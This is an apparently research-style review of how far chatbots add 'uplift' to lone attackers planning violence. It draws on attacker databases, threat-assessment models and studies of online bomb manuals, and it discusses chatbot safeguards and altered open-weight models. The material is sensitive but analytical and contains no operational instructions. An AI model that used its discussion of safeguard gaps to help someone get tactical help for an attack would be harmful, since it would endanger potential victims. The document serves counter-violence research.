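# Measuring how much chatbots help lone attackers plan violence

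## Lone attackers, chatbots and the question of uplift

A lone actor plans and carries out an attack without direction or practical help from a group, whatever the motive. Lone actors have to do their own research, and for a long time they used books, websites and online forums. Some now ask chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answer typed questions in ordinary language. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much difference this makes.

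In April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors read the chat logs of the gunman in a fatal 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given him facts available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*).

Suppose the company is right that its chatbot gave an attacker an answer that was also on the open web. Without the chatbot, he might have found the same answer in five minutes and gone ahead as he did. He might instead have misread what he found, or asked a person who then grew worried about him. Knowing that the information was public is not enough to tell which would have happened. Researchers call the difference a chatbot makes *uplift*, and most of the dispute is over its size.

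### Lone actors and targeted violence

Scholars differ on how isolated an attacker must be to count as a lone actor. Ebbrecht and Lindekilde (2023), in *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence*, exclude anyone with a direct tie to an extremist group and anyone under the direct influence of a leader or of like-minded people. They also count only mass violence committed in public within a short time, which leaves out family killings and serial murder. A looser definition works better for a question about information, because someone who has spent years reading strangers' posts on an extremist forum may still have to work out the practical side without a group's help.

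Targeted violence is violence planned in advance against a chosen person, group or place. It includes school shootings and lone terrorist attacks, but not a fight that breaks out in a bar. American agencies use the term broadly. The Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team's *Threat Assessment and Threat Management (TATM)* (2023), a guide for police and other public safety staff, treats terrorism as one form of targeted violence, and the Department of Justice describes an FBI study of 52 lone terrorist attacks in the same terms.

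Tactical information is information used to choose, prepare or carry out an attack, as distinct from the ideology or grievance behind it. The distinction isn't always clear, because one reader may learn a method from an account of an earlier attack while another comes to see the attacker as a hero.

Much research still sorts lone actors into types, each with its own presumed motive. Ebbrecht and Lindekilde list the usual types: terrorists, school shooters, workplace attackers, violent "incels" (men who call themselves involuntary celibates and blame women for it), and rampage shooters who fit none of these types. They argue that these labels often reflect how other people explained an attack. Their example is a man who killed two students and wounded two more at Aarhus University in 1994. Danes remember the attack as the country's only school shooting. Ebbrecht and Lindekilde read more than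 2,000 pages of police files and found signs of a hatred of women that people would today associate with incels. Detectives at the time had noticed such a possible motive, but the incel category did not exist yet, whereas bullying and failure at university were familiar explanations.

On this account, these attackers all have a grievance, a sense of injustice or humiliation that feeds anger and a wish for revenge. The grievance may be personal, political or, in many cases, both.

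One Danish case can show only that the labels sometimes mislead, but comparisons across many attackers provide broader support. *The role of grievance in fatal family violence* describes research from the 2010s that compared lone-actor terrorists with people who killed at schools and workplaces. The research found that most of the distinctions were superficial and that a crisis before the attack was common in every group. However, Ebbrecht and Lindekilde cite studies in which terrorists acted on political grievances far more often than other attackers did, and in which bullying or rejection lay behind many school shootings, though other studies found the pattern less consistent.

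Pooling attackers with different motives would obscure a good deal in a study of ideology, but probably less in a study of tactical information, because anyone who plans an attack has practical matters to settle, whatever the motive. Age may matter more than motive, since a teenager with little money or experience could get more out of the same chatbot answer than an adult who has both.

### From grievance to attack

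Threat assessment means judging whether a worrying person is moving towards violence, and intervening. It grew out of US Secret Service work after attacks on public figures, as Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*. Practitioners look at what a person does and says rather than whether they fit a profile, since no profile identifies attackers in advance. A team may include police, mental health staff, school administrators and others, and it may respond with arrest, counselling or just closer monitoring.

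Many of these teams use a model called the Path to Intended Violence. In this model, a person with a grievance comes to see violence as the answer to it, then researches and plans an attack, prepares for it, breaches whatever protects the target, and attacks. Two FBI studies, one covering 52 lone terrorist attacks and the other 63 "active shooters", support the general idea. Both concluded that attackers follow an observable course from thought to action, according to Police Chief Magazine's *Applying Counterterrorism Tools to Prevent Acts of Targeted Violence*. The attackers were rarely completely isolated, and in most cases several people had noticed something that concerned them.

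The path to an attack varies widely in length. According to the Star Tribune's *FBI ‘threat assessment’ teams around Minnesota*, the FBI estimates that research and planning can last from a week to two years, and that someone in the preparation stage is between 24 hours and eight days from attempting an attack. Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi (2026), in *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings*, studied 175 perpetrators of mass public shootings in the United States. Where they could identify the planning period, it averaged about ten months, but some attackers planned and acted on the same day. A chatbot that saves an evening's reading would hardly matter to someone who plans for ten months, but it might matter more to someone who acts within hours.

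Tactical information is mainly relevant to the planning and preparation stages. A chatbot could also influence someone earlier, by agreeing with their grievance or treating violence as a reasonable response to it. This would be an encouragement effect, meaning a change in a person's will to attack or in how fast they move towards an attack. Showing such an effect requires separate evidence.

The path is a weak guide to prediction because researchers drew it by looking back from attacks that had happened, and most people with a grievance never get past the beginning. Ebbrecht and Lindekilde note that if humiliation alone produced attacks, there would be far more of them. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Disrupting the Pathways to Violence* describes common elements but states that there is no single pathway. The Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team cautions that each warning sign, taken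 alone, may be lawful conduct, so a question about firearms is not enough to place someone on the path.

Leakage occurs when an attacker communicates violent intent to someone else before the attack. Estimates of how often it happens depend heavily on which attackers a study counts. Peterson and colleagues examined 170 people who committed mass public shootings between 1966 and 2019 and found leakage by 79 of them (46.5%). Among those who attacked primary and secondary schools, 12 of 13 leaked their intent. Schildkraut and colleagues report 85.7%, but they chose cases with identifiable warning behaviour, so their figure doesn't represent attackers in general. The 46.5% could be too low, because the researchers worked from public records and some attackers may have told a friend who never came forward.

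Of the 79 who leaked, 52 did so in person and only ten online. Fewer than half spoke specifically of a mass shooting, and the rest made vaguer threats of violence. The Rockefeller Institute of Government notes that people who do hear of a plan often fail to report it, either because others also know and each feels less responsible, or because they fear the consequences.

### What a chatbot does differently

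A harmless example is a householder whose boiler won't light. A search engine gives her pages that other people wrote. Some are about a different boiler, two contradict each other, and she has to decide which to trust. On a forum she can describe her own boiler, but she has to wait for a reply. An expert may answer, or nobody may, and another member may ask why she is trying to fix it herself.

A chatbot composes a single answer in seconds, drawing on patterns from an enormous training dataset and, in many products, on web pages it looks up at the time. The householder can say that she owns no tools and get an answer that allows for that. When a step fails, she can describe what happened and ask again. Without the chatbot, she would have to combine the sources and fit the answer to her situation herself, which may be the hardest part for a beginner.

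The chatbot may also decline and tell her to call an engineer, or it may give a wrong answer. Chatbots can state false things as fluently as true ones, and in a private conversation there are no other forum members to object. Beginners gain the most from having the sources combined, but they are also the least able to notice a mistake.

All this applies to an attacker too. Less work and more patient explanation would help him, while refusals and errors would slow him down. No acquaintance hears his question, so the people he knows have one less chance to become alarmed, but the company that runs the chatbot usually has a record of it. Search companies also keep records, but a chat log can contain whole paragraphs about what a person wants and why, rather than a few words at a time. The Florida prosecutors had such logs to read after the shooting, but whether anyone reads them before an attack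 depends on the company.

Chatbots and search engines are also becoming more alike. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, and chatbots search the web. Researchers asking what someone would have done "without a chatbot" therefore have to decide which of these tools to take away.

### Safeguards and open-weight models

Safeguards are a developer's attempts to stop harmful use through training, filters and account rules. In training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests. Filters are separate programs that scan users' messages and the model's output, and can block an answer or send a conversation to a human reviewer. Account rules include who may use the service, what gets a user banned and when the company calls the police. OpenAI says it has "zero tolerance" for the use of its tools in violence and keeps improving its detection of harmful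 intent, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. These policy statements do not show how often the safeguards work.

Chatbot safeguards can't work perfectly, because a hunter, a crime novelist and a frightened parent may all ask the same questions as an attacker. A company that refuses all of these questions turns away a great many harmless users for each dangerous one, but if it answers them all, it will eventually answer an attacker. Judging a user's intent depends heavily on the rest of the conversation, which sometimes contains no clue.

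The safeguards on a language model depend on where it runs. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Some developers keep the file on machines they control and let the public use the model through a website or app. These developers can watch for misuse, close accounts and tighten filters quickly. Others publish the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can download such an open-weight model and run it privately, with no operator to log its use or close an account. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse some requests, but the user can change the file. Some companies also run open-weight models as a service, and those companies control the rules and records.

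In December 2026, a coalition of American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to ask for stronger safeguards against the planning of gun violence, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*. The letters followed reports that tied AI chats to a mass shooting in Canada and to suicides in Florida and Texas. A company can add safeguards to a service it runs, but it cannot change a model that people have already downloaded.

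### Knowing, saying and achieving

Public argument about chatbots and violence often runs together what a model knows, what it will say, and what a person achieves with it.

Saying that a model "knows" something is shorthand for saying that it can produce the right information when no safeguard intervenes. Testers can measure this with exam questions, preferably on a version of the model without its safeguards. A high score shows that the model can produce the information, but not that an ordinary user could get it.

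A chatbot's answers depend on its safeguards as well as its knowledge. Researchers test what it will answer by sending harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. The refusal rate can change from one version to the next. It can also differ between a company's own chatbot and an altered copy of an open-weight model, even when the copy contains no more knowledge.

What a person achieves with a chatbot also depends on whether he understands the answer, has the money and skill to use it, and keeps his nerve, and on what he could have learned elsewhere. An answer's length and accuracy may therefore be poor measures of how much it helps, since someone may already know everything in a long answer or be stuck on the one point that a short answer covers. To measure how much chatbots help, researchers have to study people, ideally by giving some of them a chatbot and others only the older tools.

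OpenAI's statement about the Florida shooting covers what ChatGPT said and where else the information was available, but it doesn't show what an attacker gained. The same limit applies when a journalist gets a chatbot to answer a dangerous question and so learns something about what it will say.

A test of a model's tactical knowledge is more conclusive when the model fails than when it passes. If a model can neither recall nor look up a fact, it can't give that fact to an attacker. If it can, whether the fact contributes to an attack still depends on the safeguards and on the person. This doesn't apply to encouragement, because a chatbot with no correct tactical information could still strengthen someone's resolve to attack.

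## How lone attackers gathered tactical information before chatbots

Lone attackers used the internet to research their attacks long before they could ask a chatbot. They also collected manuals, practised at shooting ranges, studied earlier attackers and relied on what they had learned in the army or at work. A chatbot's effect has to be measured against these methods.

Researchers have tried to measure how often lone attackers gathered information this way, mostly by building databases of known attackers and recording what each one did beforehand. The results vary widely. In one database, a third of lone terrorists had used the internet for tactical research, and in another, more than four-fifths had learned online. The results differ partly because the attackers did and partly because of how the researchers found their information.

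### Online research by lone terrorists

In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security paid a team at Pennsylvania State University to build a database of lone-actor terrorists. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) analysed the 119 people in it. To get enough cases for statistics, the team defined "lone" broadly, including pairs who acted without a group and people whom a group had trained but who tried to attack by themselves. The database starts in 1990 and covers only people who planned their attacks in Western countries.

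*The Data Collection Challenge* (Gill, 2020) describes how student interns searched news archives and court documents to answer more than 180 questions about each lone actor. Three coders worked on each case separately, and when they disagreed the team judged which source was more reliable. By Gill's figures, 46.2% of these lone actors had used the internet for tactical research and 50.4% had a bomb-making manual. The internet figure is probably too low for recent attackers, because the database includes years when few people were online.

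A second database, covering 120 lone actors from across Europe, gives lower shares. RUSI (2016), a British defence and security think tank, helped to compile it. Gill compared the two databases and found lower shares in the European one for every behaviour he listed, including tactical research online (33%) and possession of a bomb-making manual (17.5%). He could not fully explain the gap. The two teams used different definitions, but that seems unlikely to account for a nearly threefold difference in something as concrete as owning a manual. Gill suggests that teams generally undercount when they have too few coders or sources.

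Newspaper profiles of attackers rarely mention what they did not do. Gill's data contained a definite "no" less than 5% of the time, so the team treated missing information as a "no". The 46.2% is the share of attackers with publicly reported evidence of online research. The remaining 53.8% includes attackers who did no such research and attackers whose computers no journalist wrote about.

Police files should have fewer of these gaps. *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers: Part II*, Gill's post for the online extremism research network VOX-Pol, covers 49 people who carried out or planned lone-actor attacks in the United Kingdom between 1995 and 2015. Police analysts coded the cases from investigation files, intelligence reports, interviews with case officers and, where they existed, psychological reports. They removed the names before passing the data to University College London.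 The shares were much higher than in either of the other databases.

| | Gill | RUSI | VOX-Pol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 119 lone actors, Western countries | 120 lone actors, Europe | 49 lone actors, United Kingdom |
| Tactical research or learning online | 46.2% | 33% | 81.6% |
| Bomb-making manual | 50.4% | 17.5% | 71.4% |

Better sources probably explain part of the difference, but the British sample also starts five years later than Gill's, and earlier research had found that British lone actors were more active online than American ones. The results from police files and press reports differ widely on online learning, at least, although Gill describes them as broadly similar.

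The most detailed breakdown of internet use is in *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017), which covers 223 people who had been convicted of terrorism in the United Kingdom or had died carrying out an attack there. It again relies mainly on press reports. Most of the 223 were not lone actors, since 83% had links to an attack cell. Overall, 54% had used the internet to learn about some aspect of what they intended to do, and from 2012 the share was 76%.

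"Some aspect" is broad, so the narrower categories are more useful here. Of the whole sample, 32% had prepared for an attack with online resources, 9% had chosen a target after researching it online, and one in ten had used the internet to get past a particular hurdle in their planning. The last category is the closest the older data come to the troubleshooting that a chatbot offers. Only half of the convictions related to a planned attack, so the shares among people who were planning one could be up to twice as high.

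Gill and colleagues also found that the odds of having learned online were 2.64 times as high for lone actors as for members of a cell. (The article's abstract gives the higher odds to cell members, but the results and discussion both give them to lone actors.) If half of the cell members had learned online, for example, this ratio would mean that about 73% of lone actors had, not 2.64 times as many. The researchers attribute the difference to cell members being able to pool their skills, whereas someone on his own has to look things up.

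Online learning also varied with the method and target of the attack. Among people who plotted an attack, those planning to use a bomb had 3.34 times the odds of having learned online. People who used simpler methods, such as arson or unarmed assault, were less likely to have done so. Those who plotted against government targets, which tend to be better protected, were more likely to have learned online than those who plotted against civilians. Attackers seem to have done more research when their plans required it. If so, a chatbot would have less to offer someone planning a stabbing than someone planning a bombing.

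People who learned online were more likely to have met fellow extremists in person than those who did not, and cases in which everything happened online were rare.

The spread of the internet is the nearest precedent for the spread of chatbots. Gill and colleagues summarise a 2015 study by Gill and Corner of the internet's effect on lone actors. Lone actors increasingly went online to learn and to talk to people who shared their views, younger offenders more than older ones. Offenders outside the United States were more likely to learn online, possibly because Americans could get guns more easily and had less need to search. Gill and Corner concluded that the internet had changed how lone actors learned without increasing their number. That conclusion should carry only modest weight, because lone-actor attacks are rare, many other things changed over the same years, and a steady total could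 include some people who would have given up without the internet.

### Looking up an ideology and looking up a method

A database can record both reading propaganda and researching a method as "internet use", although only the second provides tactical information. Schumann, Kenyon and Binder (2025) tried to separate the two in *Identifying distinct types of internet use*.

The researchers used risk assessments of people convicted of terrorism or related offences in England and Wales. Psychologists and probation officers wrote these between 2010 and 2021, drawing on confidential records and, in nearly all cases, interviews with the offender. The researchers excluded anyone with no sign of online activity connected to radicalisation or attack planning, which left 377 people. Of these, 30% had acted alone. In all, 109 (29%) had planned or committed an attack, and the rest had been involved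 in terrorism in some other way.

Schumann and colleagues sorted nearly all of them into three groups:

- 275 "active" users had talked to fellow extremists online, or had made or spread propaganda.
- 67 had only read about an ideology or an extremist group.
- 33 had looked up tactical information, and most of these had read ideological material as well.

In the tactical group, 86% had planned or committed an attack, compared with 30% of those who had only read about ideology and 21% of the active users. The assessors also rated each person's commitment to the cause and readiness to offend, and the groups did not differ significantly on either. On a third rating, the capability to cause serious harm, the tactical group scored higher than the active users. It also scored higher than those who had only read about ideology, but that difference could be due to chance.

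A police officer could reasonably conclude from this that a search for methods is more worrying than a search for ideology. It is harder to conclude that the information made the attacks possible, because the attackers may have decided to attack first and then looked up methods. The finding may also be partly circular. Of the 109 people who had planned or committed an attack, 78 were caught before completing it, and in some of those cases the searches may have been part of the evidence that there was a plan.

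The grouping causes another difficulty. Anyone with evidence of active use went into the active group, including 48 people who had also looked up tactical information. In total, 81 of the 377 people (21%) had sought tactical information online, but the 86% figure covers only 33 of them. A screening system that looked only for people who quietly researched methods would have missed more than half of those who had planned or committed an attack, because they were in the active group.

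That 21% is far below the 81.6% in the British police files, even though both figures come from confidential records in the same country. This is probably mainly because nearly everyone in the police sample had carried out or planned an attack, while most of the people Schumann and colleagues studied had not. Schumann and colleagues also cite Whittaker's study of 231 Islamic State supporters based in the United States, 60% of whom had used the internet for tactical purposes. That sample includes people who travelled to join the group as well as people who planned attacks.

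Ideological material was at least as common as tactical material among lone actors. In the police files, 87.8% had read or watched propaganda from a wider movement. Gill and colleagues found that 14% of their 223 offenders had chosen violence after seeing something online, which would count as an encouragement effect. The researchers could rarely establish how soon after the viewing the offender made the decision, or whether the offender had been watching similar material for years.

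### Manuals and forums

A manual on someone's hard drive is weak evidence that he learned from it. Some offenders in the 2017 study had downloaded more than anyone could plausibly absorb, and one had 17,779 files of ideological material. People who download in bulk may never open most of what they have. The shares of offenders who had manuals therefore show that the material was easy to get, which matters for the baseline, but we can infer little from them about how many attackers understood or used it.

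Forums and private messages allowed something closer to a conversation. In the same study, 29% of offenders had communicated online with other radicals, most commonly by email (15%), followed by chat rooms (9%) and discussion forums (8%). Some of these exchanges were about whether a target was legitimate, and others were about the practical details of an attack. A few would-be attackers could therefore already describe a problem and get an answer specific to it. Unlike chatbot users, they had to find a person who knew the answer and trust that person not to be a police officer.

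Right-wing extremists were more likely than jihadists to have used extremist forums. Gill and colleagues suggest that British right-wing extremists went online partly because they had few potential accomplices nearby. In the police files, 59.2% of lone actors had dealt with members of a wider network online and 51% had done so face to face.

In *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018) question whether "lone actor" is the right name. They coded 198 features of the behaviour of 55 lone actors in Europe and North America between 1986 and 2015, and found that most had social ties that were crucial to their motivation and capability to attack. If friends or online contacts used to supply some of the practical help, an attacker without a chatbot today can still turn to them as well as to a search engine.

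The two studies are not fully independent. Gill co-wrote both, and Schuurman and colleagues took 43 of their 55 cases from the 2014 database, choosing those with the most information about planning. Attackers who talked to many people probably left more information behind, so this selection may exaggerate how connected lone actors are.

### Studying and copying earlier attackers

School and mass shooters also do research, and earlier attackers are one of their main subjects. Schildkraut and colleagues recorded 13 kinds of research and planning in their study of American mass public shootings, which also supplied the planning average in the previous section. Their sources were far better than most teams', since about 145,000 of their 155,000 pages came from police, courts and other official records. All but nine of the 171 shootings happened before 2023, so chatbots could have had little effect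 on the results.

They identified some research or planning by 99 of the 175 perpetrators (56.6%). The most common kinds were:

| Behaviour | Perpetrators | Share of 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked into possible locations | 45 | 25.7% |
| Read up on earlier mass shooters | 44 | 25.1% |
| Read up on other violent criminals | 34 | 19.4% |
| Went to the location to watch it | 31 | 17.7% |
| Looked into weapons | 30 | 17.1% |

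More of the shooters had studied earlier mass shooters than had researched weapons. They looked into attacks ranging from the 1999 Columbine High School shooting to the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand. When leaking their intentions, 32 of the 175 perpetrators mentioned previous mass shootings or the people who had committed them.

Terrorists do this too, although Schildkraut and colleagues excluded terrorist attacks from their study. Almost 35% of the British lone actors in the police files had written online that they wanted to copy other terrorists, and 28.6% had read material about other lone actors.

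Few of the counts show whether someone studied an earlier attacker for the method or out of admiration. The difference matters because a chatbot's summary of an earlier attack could save some time for someone interested in the method, while an admirer may prefer the attacker's own words or the company of other admirers.

Such admirers have gathered online, including on Terrorgram, a loose network of Telegram channels that celebrated far-right attackers and urged others to follow their example. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) analyzes the language of Terrorgram material and of other lone actors' communications to trace the influence of the 2018 Pittsburgh synagogue attack. Evidence like this can show that later attackers knew about and admired an earlier one, but it is less informative about whether they learned anything practical from him. A case study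 also cannot show how many members of these communities never did anything violent.

### Military service, shooting and familiar places

Some attackers had little to look up because they already had the relevant skills. In Gill's database, 26% of lone actors had military training, as did 19% in the European database. Just over 16% of those in the British police files had received hands-on training. Among the 223 British offenders, most of whom belonged to cells, 22% had attended a terrorist training site and 9% had fought in foreign insurgencies.

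These shares are easier to interpret with a comparison group, which studies of terrorists seldom have. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared 125 lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 people from the general population and found that military experience was significantly more common among the terrorists. Part of that difference may reflect sex, since most lone actors are men and men are more likely to have served. What people learn in the military also varies, and a former clerk and a former infantryman would both count as having served.

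Civilian experience with guns is at least as relevant for mass shooters in the United States. Schildkraut and colleagues found that 68 of the 175 perpetrators (38.9%) had practised with weapons before the attack. Fifty-three had used formal shooting ranges, 20 had used informal outdoor spots and four had used simulations. The researchers counted practice only where they could establish it, so they might have missed an attacker who had grown up shooting with his family.

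Researchers could trace the source of 198 of the 305 guns that perpetrators brought to the scene. Licensed dealers had sold 118 of them, and another 29 were accessible to the perpetrator at home. Where the date was known, perpetrators had acquired the gun an average of 430 days before the shooting. The longest interval was more than 33 years, so at least some perpetrators got their guns well before they could have had a plan. Someone who has owned a gun for years needs fewer instructions, from a chatbot or anyone else, than someone who has never held one.

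Many attackers also already knew the place they attacked. A quarter of the 171 shootings happened at workplaces and another quarter at schools. Schildkraut and colleagues cite earlier research finding that mass shooters often chose places where they spent, or had spent, much of their time, and so already knew the layout and routine. An employee who walks through the building every day would learn little more about it from online research.

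The databases are poor at measuring knowledge that attackers gained offline. A search history is a dated record that can be presented in court, but nobody records what a teenager learned from an uncle who hunts. Studies based on recorded evidence will therefore tend to overstate how much of the attackers' knowledge came from the internet. The analysts who used police files had an advantage because they could ask the officers who had worked on the case, though even those officers would not have known everything.

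### How long planning took

Schildkraut and colleagues' average of about ten months covers only the 63 of 175 perpetrators whose planning they could date. The longest plan lasted more than nine years. A few plans that long can raise the average a lot, so the typical shooter may have planned for much less than ten months.

The researchers measured planning time from the first identifiable sign of planning, so they would underestimate it for someone who thought about an attack for a year before writing anything down. Someone who decided and acted in one afternoon may leave no sign that can be dated, and would then be left out of the average.

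Schuurman and colleagues built a month-by-month chronology for each of their 55 lone actors and found that most had given away their motives or capabilities months or even years before the attack. Their sources were often vague about dates, such as "between 6 and 12 months" before the event. In those cases the researchers used the earliest likely date, which makes the preparations look somewhat longer.

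These figures don't measure how long an attacker spent looking for information. A ten-month plan may include a few evenings of reading, along with saving money, waiting for a date and losing interest for weeks at a time. Gill and colleagues could establish how many hours their offenders had spent online only in isolated cases. One offender began his technical research weeks before his attack, while others reportedly spent months on theirs. Another may have spent six hours a day on extremist videos, but that time was not necessarily spent learning a method.

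### People missing from the databases

Nearly everyone in these studies either attacked or was caught, and the samples were often narrowed further. Schildkraut and colleagues started with 370 mass public shootings and kept the 171 in which they could identify warning behaviour. The excluded shooters may have planned less or hidden their plans better. Gill's method relies on press reports, so it misses plots that the authorities stopped quietly without a conviction.

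Studies of averted attacks help a little. In 2021, the US Secret Service published a study of averted plots against schools, two years after its study of school attacks that were carried out. Comparing the two can suggest why some plots fail, but studies of averted attacks include only plots that somebody discovered. Neither study would include a student who researched an attack, then gave up without telling anyone.

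Even if 80% of lone attackers looked up methods online, the danger posed by a person who does so would still depend on how many other people make the same searches for harmless reasons. That number cannot be estimated from studies of convicted terrorists. The 86% that Schumann and colleagues report applies only to people convicted of terrorism-related offences, and it would be far lower among the general public.

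To know whether online research helped attackers, researchers would want to compare them with people who had the same intention but could not find the information they were looking for. People who gave up at that point rarely come to anyone's attention, so the databases cannot show how many attacks would have happened without the sources that attackers used. They do give a reasonable picture of those sources, and so of what a chatbot has to improve on.

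## Whether lack of information is what stops attacks

A chatbot's answers can help an attacker only if a lack of knowledge was holding them back. Someone who wants to bake bread but has no oven gains nothing from a better recipe. Economists use the term "binding constraint" for the obstacle that limits the result. Removing any other obstacle does not change the result.

Sceptics doubt that information is often the binding constraint for lone actors. Their argument goes roughly like this:

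- Lone attackers mostly choose simple weapons.
- Simple weapons take little knowledge to use.
- The real limits are access to weapons, nerve, practical skill and the risk of discovery.
- Better information therefore changes little.

The argument is strong for knives and vehicles, fairly strong for guns and much weaker for home-made bombs.

### Simple weapons

Cengiz and Karademir collected data on 923 lone-actor attacks from 2010 to 2024 for HSToday's *Lone-Actor Terrorism*. Knives and other hand-held weapons were by far the most common, followed by pistols, explosives, vehicles and rifles. About half of the attacks took place in Israel and the Palestinian territories, so the ranking may partly reflect conditions there. But CIDOB's *Lone-Actor terrorism in Europe* also describes most European attacks as very simple. In *Lone Actor Terrorism*, Binder, Kenyon and Baker-Beall (2022) cite several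 studies in which attackers largely used whatever they had to hand.

Counts of completed attacks make lone actors' plans look simpler than they were. *Analysing the Processes of Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) uses the European database of 120 lone actors described in the previous section. Of the 98 plots in the database, 72 became attacks. All the identified gun plots and 92% of the blade plots went ahead, but only 45% of the explosives plots did. The figure for guns is probably too high, since the database misses plans that people quietly gave up, but the gap between explosives and other weapons is still large. *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023) reports that a count of launched attacks would miss 58.2% of violent jihadist activity in Western Europe.

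An attacker's choice of a knife is also hard to interpret. He may have wanted a knife from the start, or he may have settled for one after finding that he couldn't build anything more complicated. In the second case, the knife is a sign that missing knowledge held him back. Databases record the weapon an attacker used but seldom the one he first wanted.

### Knives, vehicles and guns

People can use a kitchen knife without a chatbot's help, and most adults can already drive. An attacker might still want information about a target, but many attack places they know well.

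Guns require more skill, though Palombi and Gomis (2016) note in *Lone-Actor Terrorism* that people can use them to great effect without much training. They analysed the same European data and concluded that access was the key question. Attackers with firearms made up only a third of the cases but caused almost 90% of the deaths. Ellis and colleagues found that gun attacks were more prominent in countries with more legally owned guns. All five German attacks involved firearms, whereas guns caused none of the deaths in Great Britain. British and German attackers could read much the same websites, so a difference in information probably doesn't explain this.

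Laws did not fully control access to guns, since 54% of the guns in the database were illegally owned. But buying a gun illegally requires money and a willing seller, which a person can't get by reading.

Practical skill may matter too. In the same database, attackers with military training killed an average of 2.29 people each, against 1.47 for the rest. Without Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, the average for the rest falls to 0.68. The authorities prevented 18% of the attacks planned by people with training and 36% of the others. Only 22 people had any training, so a few cases could shift these averages. If training did make the difference, it may have given attackers practice and discipline, which a chatbot can't provide, or knowledge of planning, some of which a chatbot could provide.

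### Home-made bombs

The sceptics' position is hardest to defend for explosives. Palombi and Gomis say a bomb-maker generally needs considerable technical knowledge and often outside help. Many lone actors have neither. One man in the database killed only himself on a busy street in Stockholm, and another lost a hand and an eye in a failed attack on a barracks in Milan.

Attackers who had instructions still rarely killed anyone with explosives. Ellis and colleagues identified 21 people who had downloaded training manuals. Ten of them launched attacks with explosives, and the authorities stopped most of the others. Only one of the ten bombings, Breivik's, directly killed anyone, and it killed eight people.

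Ellis and colleagues suggest that the manuals may have been inaccurate. If so, better instructions would have helped. But some readers may have had accurate instructions and failed to follow them, and would have needed someone to tell them what they had done wrong. The quality of the manual made no difference for those whom the police caught before they could attack.

Newer data give less reason to assume that lone actors' bombs fail. In Cengiz and Karademir's worldwide dataset, attacks with explosives, rifles or vehicles were more likely to kill than attacks with knives or pistols. They don't separate home-made bombs by how the attacker learned to make them, so their figures can't show whether better information made the bombings deadlier.

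Even when a lone bomber succeeds, finding information may be a small part of the work. *Bomb-Making for Beginners* (Stenersen, 2013) reports Breivik's claim that he spent 200 hours over two weeks finding and studying instructions, then two months making the explosives. A chatbot could probably have shortened the study more easily than making the explosives.

### Why plots fail

START's *Comparing Failed, Foiled, Completed and Successful Terrorist Attacks* reports that the authorities wholly or partly foiled 82% of jihadist plots in the United States. Most of those cases involved government surveillance or informants who joined at an early stage. The plan itself failed in only 16 cases, and the authorities also intervened in seven of those. These figures are not limited to lone actors.

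The 16 cases fit the sceptics' claim that discovery matters more than ignorance in stopping attacks. But when police arrest a man before he starts building a bomb, no one learns whether he could have built one. The cases therefore probably understate how often a lack of competence would have ended a plot.

Schuurman and colleagues found that most lone actors were poor at keeping their plans secret, and better tactical information wouldn't stop someone from telling his friends about his plans.

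However, a lack of information can also get plotters caught, though the sceptics treat the two as separate obstacles. Stenersen describes three men in Ohio who had collected training material online but apparently could not absorb it by themselves. They looked for a trainer, and the former soldier they found was working undercover for the FBI. With a good enough chatbot they might not have looked for one, although their questions could have left a record with the chatbot company.

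### Skill that instructions do not convey

The Ohio group had instructions but lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. A recipe can tell a baker to knead dough until it feels elastic, but she has to handle dough to learn how that feels.

Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, applied this idea to terrorism using the Greek concepts of *techne* and *mētis*. *Techne* is abstract technical knowledge that someone can write down as explicit steps. *Mētis* is practical knowledge that comes from experience and varies from place to place. Kenney argued that the internet spreads *techne* quite well but *mētis* poorly, which makes it an unreliable substitute for training.

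His article for the National Institute of Justice, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), draws on five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain. The doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 were well educated, but they lacked the bomb-making skills of the men who had attacked London's transport system two years earlier. Two of those men had trained in Pakistan. They had also grown up in Britain and knew how to move around without attracting attention. A lone actor who attacks his own town usually has that local knowledge, so he is more likely to lack skill with the weapon.

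An attacker has to practise to gain this skill, and neighbours or the police may notice him practising. If he doesn't practise, he is more likely to make mistakes, which the police may also notice. Kenney saw this dilemma as an advantage for law enforcement.

### What a patient adviser could add

Two years earlier, in *The Internet*, Stenersen (2008) had called the web a "resource bank" for militants rather than a virtual training camp, because plenty of material was available but hardly anyone was organising or teaching it.

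Her later article examines an attempt to do so, an explosives course for beginners that ran on a jihadist forum for about a month in 2011. The organisers posted ten lessons, set homework and answered questions. The discussion had more than 19,000 views, but only 58 members posted, nine of them regularly, and six submitted answers to the exam. The main instructor reportedly lost his internet access after two weeks. His assistant carried on for a while and then disappeared, which ended the course. Stenersen could not see the private messages or find out whether any participants intended an attack.

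She argues that dedicated people can find what they need without such a forum. She thinks it mainly helps less dedicated beginners, who don't know where to start and lack the patience for extensive research. They can ask questions there, but they depend on one or two instructors who may disappear.

A chatbot is available at any hour, which removes that dependence, and it may be able to diagnose a failure the user describes. The baker still has to learn the feel of dough, but if the chatbot can work out why her loaf collapsed, she may need three attempts instead of ten. For an attacker, fewer attempts would also mean fewer chances for someone to notice. A chatbot could therefore weaken Kenney's dilemma without conveying much tacit knowledge.

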